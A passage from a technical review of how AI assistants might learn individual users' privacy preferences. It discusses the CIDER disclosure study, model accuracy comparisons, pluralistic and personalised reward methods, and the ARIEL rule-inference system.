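| Some detail | "I know a bank manager who keeps some cash and puts the rest in funds." (67.64%) | "I keep some cash and put the rest in funds." (51.03%) | "John here. I keep some cash and put the rest in funds." (33.33%) |
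| Very detailed | "I know a bank manager with 15,000 in savings, 4,000 in checking and 800 a month going into index funds." (55.94%) | "I have 15,000 in savings, 4,000 in checking and 800 a month going into index funds." (44.42%) | "John here. I have 15,000 in savings, 4,000 in checking and 800 a month going into index funds." (29.21%) |

Adding a name to the vague, anonymous version lowered acceptance by 37 percentage points, about twice the 18-point drop from making that version very detailed.

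In 72% of the sets of nine versions, people accepted some versions and rejected others. They accepted all nine in 15% and rejected all nine in 13%. A reward model that learned only whether to share or withhold would therefore represent most of these people badly.

Overall, people accepted 49.89% of the versions, although every scenario breaks a norm. This is weaker evidence that people's preferences conflict with norms than it seems, because the vaguest anonymous version of John's message discloses almost nothing. Someone can accept that version and still think he shouldn't publish his bank balances. The 29% acceptance rate for the most detailed named version is better evidence that some people's preferences depart from the norm.

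### Whose information, and who sends it

Each participant imagined being the sender, subject, or recipient of the message, and kept that role in every scenario. Only 37% of the sets come from people judging the disclosure of their own information. The rest come from people judging whether they would pass on someone else's information or be comfortable receiving it. The overall accuracy figures combine all three roles, so they don't show how well a model predicts what people want to keep private about themselves.

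Half of the participants also read that an AI assistant was sending the message. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the same people, reports that this made them warier of names but not of detail. People who imagined sharing their own information without an assistant showed no significant reluctance to be named. When an assistant sent the message, they accepted the named versions with little or moderate detail about 24 points less often.

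This is a problem for an assistant that learns from its user's old emails. A user who tells colleagues about her savings may not want her assistant to do so in her name, and an assistant that learned from those emails would overestimate how much she wants it to share. CIDER's tests avoid this problem because each participant kept the same role and the same kind of sender throughout.

### The person and the situation

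On average, two people in the same situation (the same scenario, role and kind of sender) gave the same answer to 59% of the nine versions. The same person's answers in two different situations matched for 64%. Given the acceptance rates in the table, the answers of two different people in two different situations would match by chance for about 54%.

Being in the same situation therefore adds about 5 points of agreement, and being the same person adds about 10. Neither is enough to predict someone's answers. People changed more than a third of their answers between situations, and nobody gave the same set of answers every time. The 10-point figure may be a little high, because part of it could come from keeping the same role or from a habit of clicking yes.

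In the statistical model from the companion study by Guo and colleagues, acceptance also depends more on the person than on the scenario. When the information belongs to the sender and the typical person is equally likely to accept or reject a version, the model's estimates imply that someone one standard deviation more open than average would accept it 81% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less open would accept it 19% of the time. The same two-standard-deviation difference between scenarios would change acceptance only from 63% to 37%.

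The choice of scenarios probably exaggerates this contrast. All 60 violate a norm, so they differ less than everyday situations do. If Guo and colleagues had included ordinary messages, such as a patient telling a doctor about their allergies, the situation would have mattered more. Martin and Nissenbaum used vignettes covering a wider range of company practices and found that context mattered far more than the type of person.

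CIDER's demographic table doesn't list participants' countries, but the companion study reports that all were based in the United States. Country of residence therefore can't explain any of the disagreement between them. CIDER also can't show whether past choices would predict a person's limits as well in India or Germany, or whether adding a country label would improve the predictions.

Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness. In 19% of the sets, people accepted a more detailed version of a message while rejecting a vaguer one. A person could have a reason for this, but misreading a message or clicking the wrong button would have the same result. Guo and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question twice and collected each person's answers in one session, so nobody knows how many answers would stay the same a month later.

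Participants also answered 12 questions measuring their general need for privacy. Their scores did not significantly predict how much they accepted overall, but they helped predict reactions to names. For named messages about someone else, the model's estimated acceptance rate was 25% for people one standard deviation below the average need for privacy and 15% for people one standard deviation above it. For anonymous messages, the two groups hardly differed.

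### Learning from six past scenarios

For the main test, Guo and colleagues gave each model a person's answers to six scenarios, 54 answers in all, and asked it to predict the person's answers to the rest. This produced 636 predictions of nine answers each. In one condition, the history contained only the yes and no answers, in shuffled order, so a model could see how many versions the person had accepted but not which ones. In another, the history also gave each version's levels of detail and identifiability. A third condition supplied the full text of the scenarios and messages. The researchers put the history in the prompt without training the models.

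| Model | No history | Answers only | Answers and levels | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.87% | 65.86% | 68.69% | 72.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.57% | 66.64% | 69.41% | 71.98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.70% | 61.77% | 66.18% | 68.29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.57% | 56.61% | 62.97% | 63.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.34% | 51.88% | 58.50% | 57.77% |

GPT-5.4 gained 4 points from information on how often the person had said yes. Adding the kinds of version they had accepted raised this by 3 points, and adding the text of the messages raised it by almost 4 more. The small models gained less overall, and little or nothing from the text. Adding more past scenarios had diminishing returns. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 65.37% with one, 71.07% with four and 72.45% with six.

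An older study reported higher accuracy from less information. In *Privacy Expectations and Preferences in an IoT World*, Emami Naeini, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2017) predicted people's preferences about data collection by connected devices with up to 86% accuracy after observing three decisions. Accuracy depends on how evenly the answers divide, so the higher figure doesn't show that these preferences are easier to predict. Always guessing the same answer is right half the time in CIDER, but it was right almost three-quarters of the time in the eight-country survey by Li and colleagues.

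*PrivacySIM* (2026) instead has language models predict people's answers from descriptions of their experiences, privacy attitudes and sometimes demographics. The answers come from five published studies. A developer could use such descriptions for a new user who hasn't made any choices yet, but attitudes had only a weak effect in CIDER, so the descriptions may be of limited help.

### What a pooled reward could have scored

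The improvement from 61.87% to 72.45% overstates the value of knowing the individual, because the models without history also had no answers from CIDER's other participants. A pooled reward model would have been trained on those answers. Even a rule that ignores the scenario and gives the more common answer for each of the nine kinds of version would be right about 62.4% of the time, slightly better than GPT-5.4 without history.

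Eight of the 12 models scored 64% or less even when given the full text of six past scenarios. They may have learned little from this history except that people tend to accept vague, anonymous messages and reject detailed, named ones, which the table of acceptance rates already shows.

The agreement figure also sets an upper limit on the accuracy of pooled rewards. Suppose a share p of people accept a particular version in a particular situation. Two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a rule that gives everyone the same answer is right for at most a share p or 1 − p of them, whichever is larger. If p is 0.71, agreement is 0.59 and the best such rule is right 71% of the time. Agreement varies between situations, but if the average stays the same, this variation can only lower the best rule's average accuracy. So with an average agreement of 0.59, no pooled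 reward could be right much more than 71% of the time, however much data it learned from.

GPT-5.4 is about one point above this limit. A well-fitted pooled reward would probably score between 62% and 71%, so knowing the person probably added between 1 and 10 points. Guo and colleagues could narrow this range by fitting a pooled reward to their data. Loiseau and colleagues showed that a model with only 150 million parameters can learn average privacy ratings, so the test needn't take much compute.

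Stronger evidence for using personal history comes from the third of situations in which people disagreed most. Agreement there was below 0.53, so a pooled rule could be right at most about 62% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 69% of the time. (Since only about five people judged each situation, chance affected which ones fell into this third, and the true limit could be a few points higher.)

Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's predictions with a group baseline and reported that the individual prediction was closer to the person's real answers in 67.9% of cases. The comparison is unfair to the group baseline because of how they calculated it. They averaged other people's answers in the same situation, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and measured how far that average was from the person's own answer. If 70% of people say yes, the average is 0.7, which is 0.3 away from a yes and 0.7 away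 from a no, so its expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Predicting yes for everyone would have an expected error of 0.3.

GPT-5.4 avoided this penalty because it had to answer yes or no. A majority vote would avoid it too. Suppose 70% of people give the majority answer on each of the nine versions. A majority vote then beats the average it was calculated from whenever it matches the person on at least five versions, which would happen 90% of the time if the matches were independent. Real answers are not independent, and people are more divided about some versions than others, so the actual figure could be quite different. But the example shows that a rule can easily win this kind of comparison without using any information about the person.

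The researchers also compared GPT-5.4 with a norm that rejects all nine versions. GPT-5.4's individual predictions were closer in 60.7% of cases and tied in 22.3%. But few people would say that a privacy norm forbids even the vaguest anonymous messages, so this baseline is also easy to beat.

### Better predictions can do more harm

Giving GPT-5.4 a person's past choices reduced some of its errors and increased others. In the very detailed, partly identifiable versions, such as the one in which John gives his balances without his name, people accept about 44 of every 100 disclosures and reject 56. Adding the past choices would reduce GPT-5.4's wrong rejections from about 41 to 21 per 100 disclosures, but increase its wrong approvals from about 2 to 12.

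History therefore reduces the number of errors by about a fifth. But if over-disclosure is nine times as harmful as over-withholding, history raises the total harm from 2 × 9 + 41 = 59 to 12 × 9 + 21 = 129. For this kind of version, history reduces harm only if over-disclosure is less than about twice as harmful as over-withholding. A developer could apply a stricter threshold if the models gave probabilities, but Guo and colleagues asked them only for yes-or-no answers.

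Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that reduced both errors for all nine kinds of version. GPT-5.4 differed partly because it started out refusing almost everything, but the two models ended up with similar error rates. For the same detailed versions, Claude wrongly approved 24% of the disclosures that people rejected and wrongly rejected 44% of those they accepted, compared with 22% and 48% for GPT-5.4.

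Qwen3.5-9B moved towards the majority answer. For the vaguest anonymous versions, it wrongly approved 74% of the disclosures that people rejected, up from 48%. For the most detailed named versions, it wrongly rejected 80% of those that people accepted, up from 56%. In both cases, it became less accurate for people with unusual preferences, whom personalisation is supposed to help.

One of GPT-5.4's worst predictions was about John's savings. The participant who imagined being John had been open about other personal matters, so GPT-5.4 concluded that they "would likely be comfortable with every phrasing here." The participant rejected all nine phrasings. Guo and colleagues identify this as a recurring error, in which models assume that people are happy to share information about themselves. Someone can be open about their health or politics and still keep their finances private, as did many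 employees at the Southeast Asian bank, even when offered $125. CIDER has only five scenarios about money and none about salaries, so a participant's history often contained little information about their financial privacy preferences.

The opposite error was more common. In 261 of the 433 predictions that got all nine answers wrong, the model predicted that the person would reject everything, but the person accepted everything. In 64 the reverse happened, and the rest were mixed. In one case, a participant playing a coach accepted every version of telling a close friend about an athlete's knee injury, but GPT-5.4 predicted rejection because it treated the coach's professional duty as ruling this out. Whether an assistant should follow that preference is a separate question, because the information is about the athlete.

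The companion study warns against relying only on a user's past sharing, and argues that users should be able to inspect and manage what an assistant discloses. Writing explicit rules is one way to do this. Prediction also creates a privacy risk, because a record of what someone has agreed or refused to disclose is itself sensitive, and the models that predicted best usually run on a company's servers. Smaller models can run on the user's device, so the record can stay there, but they predicted less accurately, and prompting Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step did not improve its accuracy.

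## Pluralistic rewards applied to a privacy decision

CIDER put each person's past choices in a prompt and did not train a model on them. Researchers have also proposed many pluralistic reward methods, which change the reward itself so that it still reflects disagreement between people after training. On the salary question, most of the benefit comes from learning something about the individual user. In tests on real people's choices, the gains from doing that have been small.

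### Three kinds of pluralism

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three goals in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, side by side or in one synthesis. A steerable model faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as people in some reference group do, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

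P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is how often people in group g give it.

Overton pluralism makes little sense when a colleague asks what the user earns, because a reply that includes both her salary and a polite refusal still discloses her salary. The assistant could show her all the reasonable replies first, but that amounts to asking her which one to send. Steerable pluralism is closer to what she needs, provided the assistant knows which privacy preferences to follow.

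Distributional pluralism is easy to test on the earlier population, in which 70% of people want the figure shared and 30% want it withheld. Suppose the assistant can only state the figure or decline, knows nothing about its user, and shares with probability q. The proportion of people who get the reply they want is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This rises steadily with q, so no mixture of the two replies pleases more people than always sharing. An assistant can please more than 70% of people only by treating users differently.

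### Protecting the worst-off group

After their result against single rewards, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method called MaxMin-RLHF. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains the assistant to maximise the lowest average reward among the groups, minus the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. In practice, each training step helps whichever group is worst off at the time.

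In the salary example, if the assistant shares the figure with probability q, the people who want it shared are satisfied with probability q and the others with probability 1 − q. The objective maximizes the smaller of these two probabilities, so the assistant shares the figure with probability one half. It would do the same if only 3% of people wanted the figure withheld, because the objective ignores the size of the groups.

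How often the assistant should share depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly sharing does 10 units of harm and wrongly withholding does 1, sharing one time in 11 is best for the worst-off group and leaves both groups with an expected harm of 0.91. But the Bradley–Terry scores don't measure these harms, and their zero point is arbitrary. Suppose each group scores the reply it wants at 1 and the other at 0. Adding 1 to both of the withholding group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes that group look so well off that the assistant always shares. A developer therefore has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before deciding which group is worst off.

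The method works best when one reply can please everybody. In a small experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the trained model wrote reviews that were both. Other tests used three pairs of groups played by GPT-4. Judged by the minority's preferences, a model trained on a single reward from a 10:1 mixture beat the original model 45% to 46% of the time, while MaxMin-RLHF beat it 56% to 60% of the time, with no loss for the majority. In the privacy decision, a salary range could be the reply that suits both groups. If both valued it at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, giving everyone the range would be better than the coin toss.

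Other rules for combining group rewards lie between the minimum and the maximum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several, treating countries in the Pew Research Center's global surveys as groups. Each group scores the model's answers locally and sends only the scores to a central server, which is useful if the underlying data concern privacy. Their adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far, and they report that it was fairer than the fixed rules while staying competitive on alignment. None of the fixed rules decides the salary case, because each reply is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, so the minimum, average and maximum all produce a tie.

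### Matching the proportions

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to address hidden context. It gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Training fits these distributions so that a random draw for one response beats a random draw for another about as often as people preferred the first response. A developer can see from a wide spread that people disagree, but the assistant can't use the spread to determine which side its own user is on.

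*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models preferring one response matches the share of people who prefer it. In the salary example, a set that gives a weight of 0.7 to a model that ranks sharing first and 0.3 to one that ranks declining first is perfectly calibrated. Exact calibration is computationally hard in general, but it can be approximated by training each new model on the disagreement that the existing models don't account for.

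On four datasets, one of which used scores from AI models in place of human judgments, two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest calibration error that any single ranking could achieve. That is a low bar, because a single ranking can't represent a split in preferences. In the salary example, 70% of people prefer the figure, but a ranking that puts it first predicts 100%, for a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward with a gap of 0.85 predicts the 70% exactly if the developer converts the gap to a probability. The benefit of the set is that each reward model has a consistent point of view, on which a developer can train a separate assistant.

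The method works without records of who made which choice. This makes data easier to collect but limits what the models can represent. If 30% of people want their salary withheld and 30% want an illness withheld, those shares are the same whether or not the two groups are the same people. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same data, so their models needn't correspond to any real group.

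Several people also have to judge each comparison. PrivacyAlign typically has two annotations per training pair. If people split 70–30, estimating that split from two of them gives an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.105, which is more than the 0.09 from ignoring the minority. Many comparisons together can still reveal a pattern, but a single one provides little evidence of how people are divided.

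Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, at a limited cost in calibration. The definition of an outlier matters for privacy. If the same 30% disagreed with the majority on every question, a model representing them would disagree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the majority's model. At the strictest cut-off the theorem covers, twice the lowest achievable disagreement, the minority's model would count as an outlier. (The guarantee on calibration is empty at that setting, so the theorem is no argument for using it.)

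*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method. It compares each reply with every alternative and records the smallest share of people who prefer that reply in any of those comparisons. The assistant then gives the replies in proportion to these numbers. With only two replies, the numbers are the population shares, so the assistant states the figure 70% of the time and declines 30% of the time.

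Weakly optimising a pooled reward produced the same mixture, which satisfies only 58% of people. Those who want their salary withheld have it withheld 30% of the time instead of never, but the mixture is correct only as a description of the population's preferences.

Adding a third possible reply creates a different problem. In the earlier example with a salary range, 60% of people liked the figure best, while the other 40% liked the range best and the figure least. The method gives the figure 60% of the time and the range 40% of the time, which matches people's first choices. But the 40% who like the figure least would also get it 60% of the time, so 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of users would receive their last choice, whereas none would if everyone got the range.

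Proportionality suits repeated decisions. Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF recommended films that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, while the most proportional setting did so 60% of the time. But the proportional setting recommended every film at least 49% as often as its share of first-place supporters would warrant, whereas RLHF never recommended some films. Someone who gets a poor film may get a good one next time, but once a colleague learns the salary, the disclosure can't be undone. Halpern and colleagues themselves caution that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on sensitive matters.

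A set of rewards is more useful if the user can pick from it. Halpern and colleagues describe a steerable mode in which the system answers with the assistant that best matches a declared preference. A developer could train an open assistant and a discreet one and let each user choose, which would solve the 58% problem for everyone whose wishes fit one of the two.

### Inferring the user from a few answers

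Many users will never declare a preference, so some methods infer one from their choices. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, has an encoder that turns a user's past choices into a probability distribution over a few numbers, z, that represent her. The reward r(x, y, z) then depends on those numbers. Training maximises

E[log P(choices | z)] − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

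The first term measures how well z predicts the user's choices. The second penalizes moving the estimate, q, away from the population's distribution, p, so a user with little history is treated much like everyone else. PAL, another such method, learns a few prototypes and describes each user as a weighted combination of them, according to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025).

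A simplified version shows how much a few answers could help. Suppose each user either wants such information shared or wants it withheld and, as in the earlier comparison with pooling, each past answer reveals which with 80% reliability. Before any answers, the probability that a user wants her salary withheld is 30%. After one "withhold" answer it is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

and after two it is 87%. One "share" answer lowers it to about 10%.

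The table compares several policies. The last column again assumes that wrongly sharing does 10 units of harm and wrongly withholding does 1.

| Policy | Satisfied, of those who want sharing | Satisfied, of those who want withholding | Satisfied overall | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 100% | 0% | 70% | 3.00 |
| Share 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 58% | 2.31 |
| Share half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.85 |
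| Always withhold | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Follow one past answer | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.74 |
| Use two answers and follow the likelier type | 96% | 64% | 86% | 1.11 |
| Share only if both of two answers were "share" | 64% | 96% | 74% | 0.37 |

Using one answer from each user already satisfies more people than pooling does. A second answer raises overall satisfaction to 86%, but satisfaction among those who want their salary withheld falls from 80% to 64%. When a user's two answers conflict, correct inference favors the more common type, so most of the mistakes affect the minority.

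Ranking by harm gives a different order. Following one answer does slightly more harm than always withholding. Two answers cut the harm almost in half if the assistant shares only when they agree. To apply such a rule, an assistant needs to know how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* keeps a distribution for each user instead of a single best guess, which would make this easier.

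The 80% reliability is probably too high. In CIDER, the same person's answers in two situations matched about 10 percentage points more often than chance. In this example, that much agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 74%, which lowers the probabilities after one and two "withhold" answers to 55% and 78%.

### Shared scores with personal weights

Reward factorisation uses the same few scoring functions for everyone but weights them differently for each user, as in the earlier example of informativeness and discretion. LoRe, a method from Bose and colleagues (2025), requires the weights to be positive and to add up to 1. If the only shared function scores openness, LoRe therefore has to treat every user as liking openness, even those who dislike it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* allows negative weights, so that Ana can reward openness and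 Bo can penalise it. On simulated users with opposing tastes, its method was right 89% of the time with a single shared function, while LoRe was right 51% of the time and needed a second function to reach similar accuracy.

The paper also splits each user's weights into a population part and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Setting every δ_u to zero turns the model back into a pooled reward, so researchers can measure exactly what the personal part contributes.

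Meta-learning aims to find a new user's weights quickly. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) begin with the same weights for every user, then adjust them by a small step in the direction that best explains the user's few known choices. They train the starting weights so that this step leads to good predictions of each user's other choices, with extra emphasis on users who are hard to predict.

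The starting point matters a great deal when there is only one choice to learn from. Suppose a single weight sets the score gap in favour of sharing the salary, and the assistant starts from the pooled gap of 0.85. After one "withhold" choice, a step of size 1 lowers the gap by σ(0.85) = 0.7, to 0.15, so the assistant still shares until a second such choice makes the gap negative. From a starting gap of 0.5, one choice is enough to lower the gap to −0.12. Meta-learning searches for starting points like 0.5, but they give a less confident prediction for users with no history.

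### Real people and invented users

Each accuracy below is the percentage of unseen choices that the reward predicted correctly. PRISM and Community Alignment contain people's choices between chatbot answers, and Reddit TLDR contains their choices between summaries. In the last two rows, the researchers added the disagreement themselves.

| Test | Users | Data per user | Pooled reward | Personal rewards |
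|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Cai and colleagues) | 1,287 | About 6 dialogues | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Reddit TLDR (Cai and colleagues) | 40 | 100 pairs, or 50 for new users | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Reddit TLDR (Cai and colleagues) | 40 | 150 pairs, or 50 for new users | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Community Alignment (*Reward Basis Decomposition*) | 200 | Median of 225 pairs | About 67% | About 67% |
| PRISM with planted opposites (*Reward Basis Decomposition*) | Two opposing groups | As in PRISM | 57% | 88% |
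| Simulated personas (*Reward Basis Decomposition*) | 60 | 240 pairs | 52% | 91% |

With real preferences, personal rewards added about one percentage point at best. Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% on PRISM, but that version uses a newer base model than most of the methods they compare it with. The other personalised methods did no better than the pooled reward on PRISM, with VPL scoring 64.3%, LoRe 63.0% and PAL 61.5%.

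The result in *Reward Basis Decomposition* is more discouraging because a lack of data doesn't easily explain it. Removing the personal part changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and restricting the test to the 37 users with at least 250 pairs didn't help. Adapting to a new user from five pairs made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the population's weights. Yet the method found strong opposing preferences when the researchers planted them in PRISM. So PRISM's users probably don't differ in that simple way, though the method could have missed weaker or more complicated differences. Even with simulated users, it matched only about half to their own preferences.

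Some earlier results were inflated. LoRe's published code formatted preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. When the researchers corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

Benchmarks with invented users can mislead too. Of the three widely used benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), two construct users from different dimensions of answer quality, and the third, PersonalLLM, simulates them by mixing existing reward models. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) used PersonalLLM to test adaptation to five simulated users with 50 examples each. A single reward was already right 92.4% of the time, probably because each example paired one of a user's highest-ranked answers with one of the lowest. This left little to personalise, and two of the methods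 got worse after adapting. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes the evidence for personalisation as mixed and cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which ordinary rewards often matched or beat personalised ones.

Personal rewards might still work for privacy. People choosing between two chatbot answers often agree on which is better, whereas users disagree directly about the salary question, which makes it more like the planted opposites.

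### Users with unusual preferences

An average gain can hide failure for the users these methods are supposed to help. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAFO* on the DSP dataset. They assigned each user one of five preference types. Two types were common (60% and 25% of users) and three were rare (5% each).

| Reward | Accuracy for rare types | Accuracy for common types |
|---|---|---|
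| Pooled | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF, which learns an embedding for each user | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF trained further on rare types only | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Although VPL receives information about the user, it predicted the choices of rare user types no better than the pooled reward did, and much less accurately than a coin toss. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains more examples of common preferences, and more consistent ones. A model that can represent minority preferences may therefore still fail to learn them.

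PAFO trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains one model to reproduce the specialists' score gaps without being given the user's group. This helped the rare types with almost no harm to the common ones. But training required a group label for each user, which the researchers had because they had assigned the types. Nobody has such labels for the people who want their salaries withheld, and Westin's types would be a poor substitute.

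Cai and colleagues looked for badly served users without using labels. For the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, their method was right about 38% of the time. The extra emphasis on hard users contributed less than one percentage point of that. The 38% figure overstates the problem because the model will do badly on some users by chance. If every user had 15 test choices and the model had a 65% chance of getting each one right, its accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth would still be about 43%.

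Another way to make up for short histories is to generate more data. *PerSPL* (2026) has a personalised reward model label additional responses on each user's behalf, then trains on those labels along with the real ones. This could also reinforce the model's mistakes. If it wrongly predicts from two answers that Bo is open about money, it may generate many more labels that match that prediction.

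### Missing tests on privacy

None of these experiments used people's judgments about privacy, and no published test of a pluralistic or personalised reward appears to have done so. Two projects come close. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025) proposes that an agent learn a reward for each user, R_user(C, a), where C is the context, described in the terms of contextual integrity, and a is the agent's action. A positive value means that, for this user, the benefit outweighs the privacy risk. This kind of reward suits the salary question, but the proposal is a framework that still has to be fitted to real choices.

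*Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) tests whether agents can follow different users' limits. It divides information that would be appropriate to share into four profiles: one strict about everything and three open about contact details, health or preferences. The method adjusts selected attention heads (components that control which parts of the text a model draws on) while the model answers, and it reduced both over-sharing and over-refusal. But it doesn't learn a reward, and the researchers designed the profiles themselves.

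CIDER's data would support a proper test because most participants gave about 90 answers each, and many disagreed about the same message. A researcher could fit a pooled reward with and without personal weights, compare the two on situations left out of training, and report the results separately for people who often sided with the minority. PrivacyAlign is less suitable because each annotator judged only six pairs.

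### Changing preferences and coarse types

A personal reward can also become outdated. Employees at the Southeast Asian bank were more secretive when they felt well paid, so a raise might change what a similar user wants. Suppose one person in five changes sides over a year, with equal numbers moving in each direction. After one "withhold" answer, the probability that the user wants her salary withheld would fall from 63% on the day she answered to 47% a year later. After two such answers, it would fall from 87% to 60%. The assistant could give old choices less weight, but it would then have even less evidence from an already short history.

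The methods also differ in how much variety they allow within a person. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm needs the number of groups in advance. It sorted every simulated user correctly, but the researchers had told it to look for two groups, which was the number in the data. Weighting shared functions lets people differ in more ways, though Cai and colleagues found no noticeable gain from using more than two functions. That result may reflect chatbot preferences or short histories, and a developer who used only two functions for privacy could easily lose the distinctions between salary, health and family.

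More data doesn't fix a model that has too few user types. Bo talks freely about his health but keeps his salary private. If the model has only "open" and "guarded" types, each candid answer about his health counts as evidence that he would share his salary. After ten such answers, the calculation with 80% reliability gives a probability of less than one in two million that he wants his salary withheld.

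## Asking users for their own rules, and the limits of following them

Bo could tell his assistant to keep his salary private, so it wouldn't have to guess. The assistant could follow that rule without a history of his choices or a theory about what type of person he is. But people write rules that contradict their own decisions, language models sometimes break the rules they are given, and a rule about one person's information can expose someone else's.

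### Five questions about a phone

Smartphone apps raised this problem long before AI assistants did. Spice (2016), in the Carnegie Mellon University news release *It's Automatic*, reports that choosing which apps may use a phone's location, contacts or camera takes well over a hundred decisions. Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016), in *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, describe an assistant that asks at most five yes-or-no questions instead. They collected permission settings from 84 Android users, mostly young men, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the users into seven profiles. The assistant placed each new user in a profile based on her answers, for instance about letting apps use her location for advertising, and then recommended permissions to switch off.

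Of the 84 people, 67 were generally permissive and shared one profile, while two who denied most requests shared another. The remaining 15 were spread over five other profiles, so the assistant had very little data about people with unusual preferences.

Inverardi and colleagues report that 49 of the 72 participants in the final study used the assistant. According to *Follow My Recommendations*, the published version, these users adopted 78.7% of its recommendations and later changed only 5.1% of those settings. These are good results for five questions, but they measure acceptance. The assistant only recommended denying access, and 13 of its 29 users in the earlier draft received no recommendations, so the figures are weak evidence of how well it served permissive people. *Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014) compared personalisation with pooling more directly. It showed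 users either personalised settings or the most popular ones, on otherwise identical screens, and users preferred the personalised settings.

### What a past decision implies

ARIEL, a system for AI agents, derives rules from a user's earlier decisions. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, describe each request for information by the five parameters of contextual integrity. A language model then builds ladders for each user, which rank types of information by sensitivity, recipients by trust, and so on. When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter and compares their positions on the relevant ladder. If R is the new request, R′ is a past one, and R ≤ R′ means that R asks for no more than R′ did, the rules are:

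- if the user approved R′ and R ≤ R′, approve R;
- if the user refused R′ and R′ ≤ R, refuse R.

Suppose a user once let her assistant tell a colleague her exact salary. If the colleague now wants only a range, ARIEL approves the request because a range reveals less. But if she had approved only a range and the colleague now wants the exact figure, her earlier decision doesn't settle the request, so ARIEL asks her. When several past decisions apply and conflict, ARIEL follows the majority, and it asks her if they are tied. She can trace any answer back to the decisions that produced it.

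Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys, one about smart-home assistants (500 people) and one about student records (302 people). The system had to predict each person's answers to 10 requests, using their answers to 60 others as the history. The table shows the results with GPT-5. The error rates were calculated from the F-measures in the paper and cover only the requests the system decided.

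| Method | Smart home: asks the user | Smart home: errors | Education: asks the user | Education: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 35.3% | 0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5's own idea of the norms | 0% | 33.4% | 0% | 40.4% |
| A list of norms from the survey | 0% | 34.1% | 0% | 37.8% |
| Past decisions in the prompt | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 20.6% |
| The same, with permission to abstain | 2% | 12.3% | 2% | 20.3% |
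| ARIEL | 24% | 7.9% | 47% | 12.6% |

General norms hardly improved on refusing everything, while past decisions helped a great deal. (As with CIDER, the comparison lacks a pooled reward fitted to the other participants' answers, which would probably have beaten a short list of norms.)

ARIEL's advantage over the simpler prompts comes mostly from choosing which requests to decide. On the requests that ARIEL decided, GPT-5 with past decisions in its prompt had error rates of 8.5% and 14.0%, only slightly worse than ARIEL's. On the requests that ARIEL passed to the user, the same prompt was wrong more than a quarter of the time. ARIEL is therefore good at identifying which requests to pass to the user. GPT-5 was not, since it abstained on only 2% of requests when allowed to.

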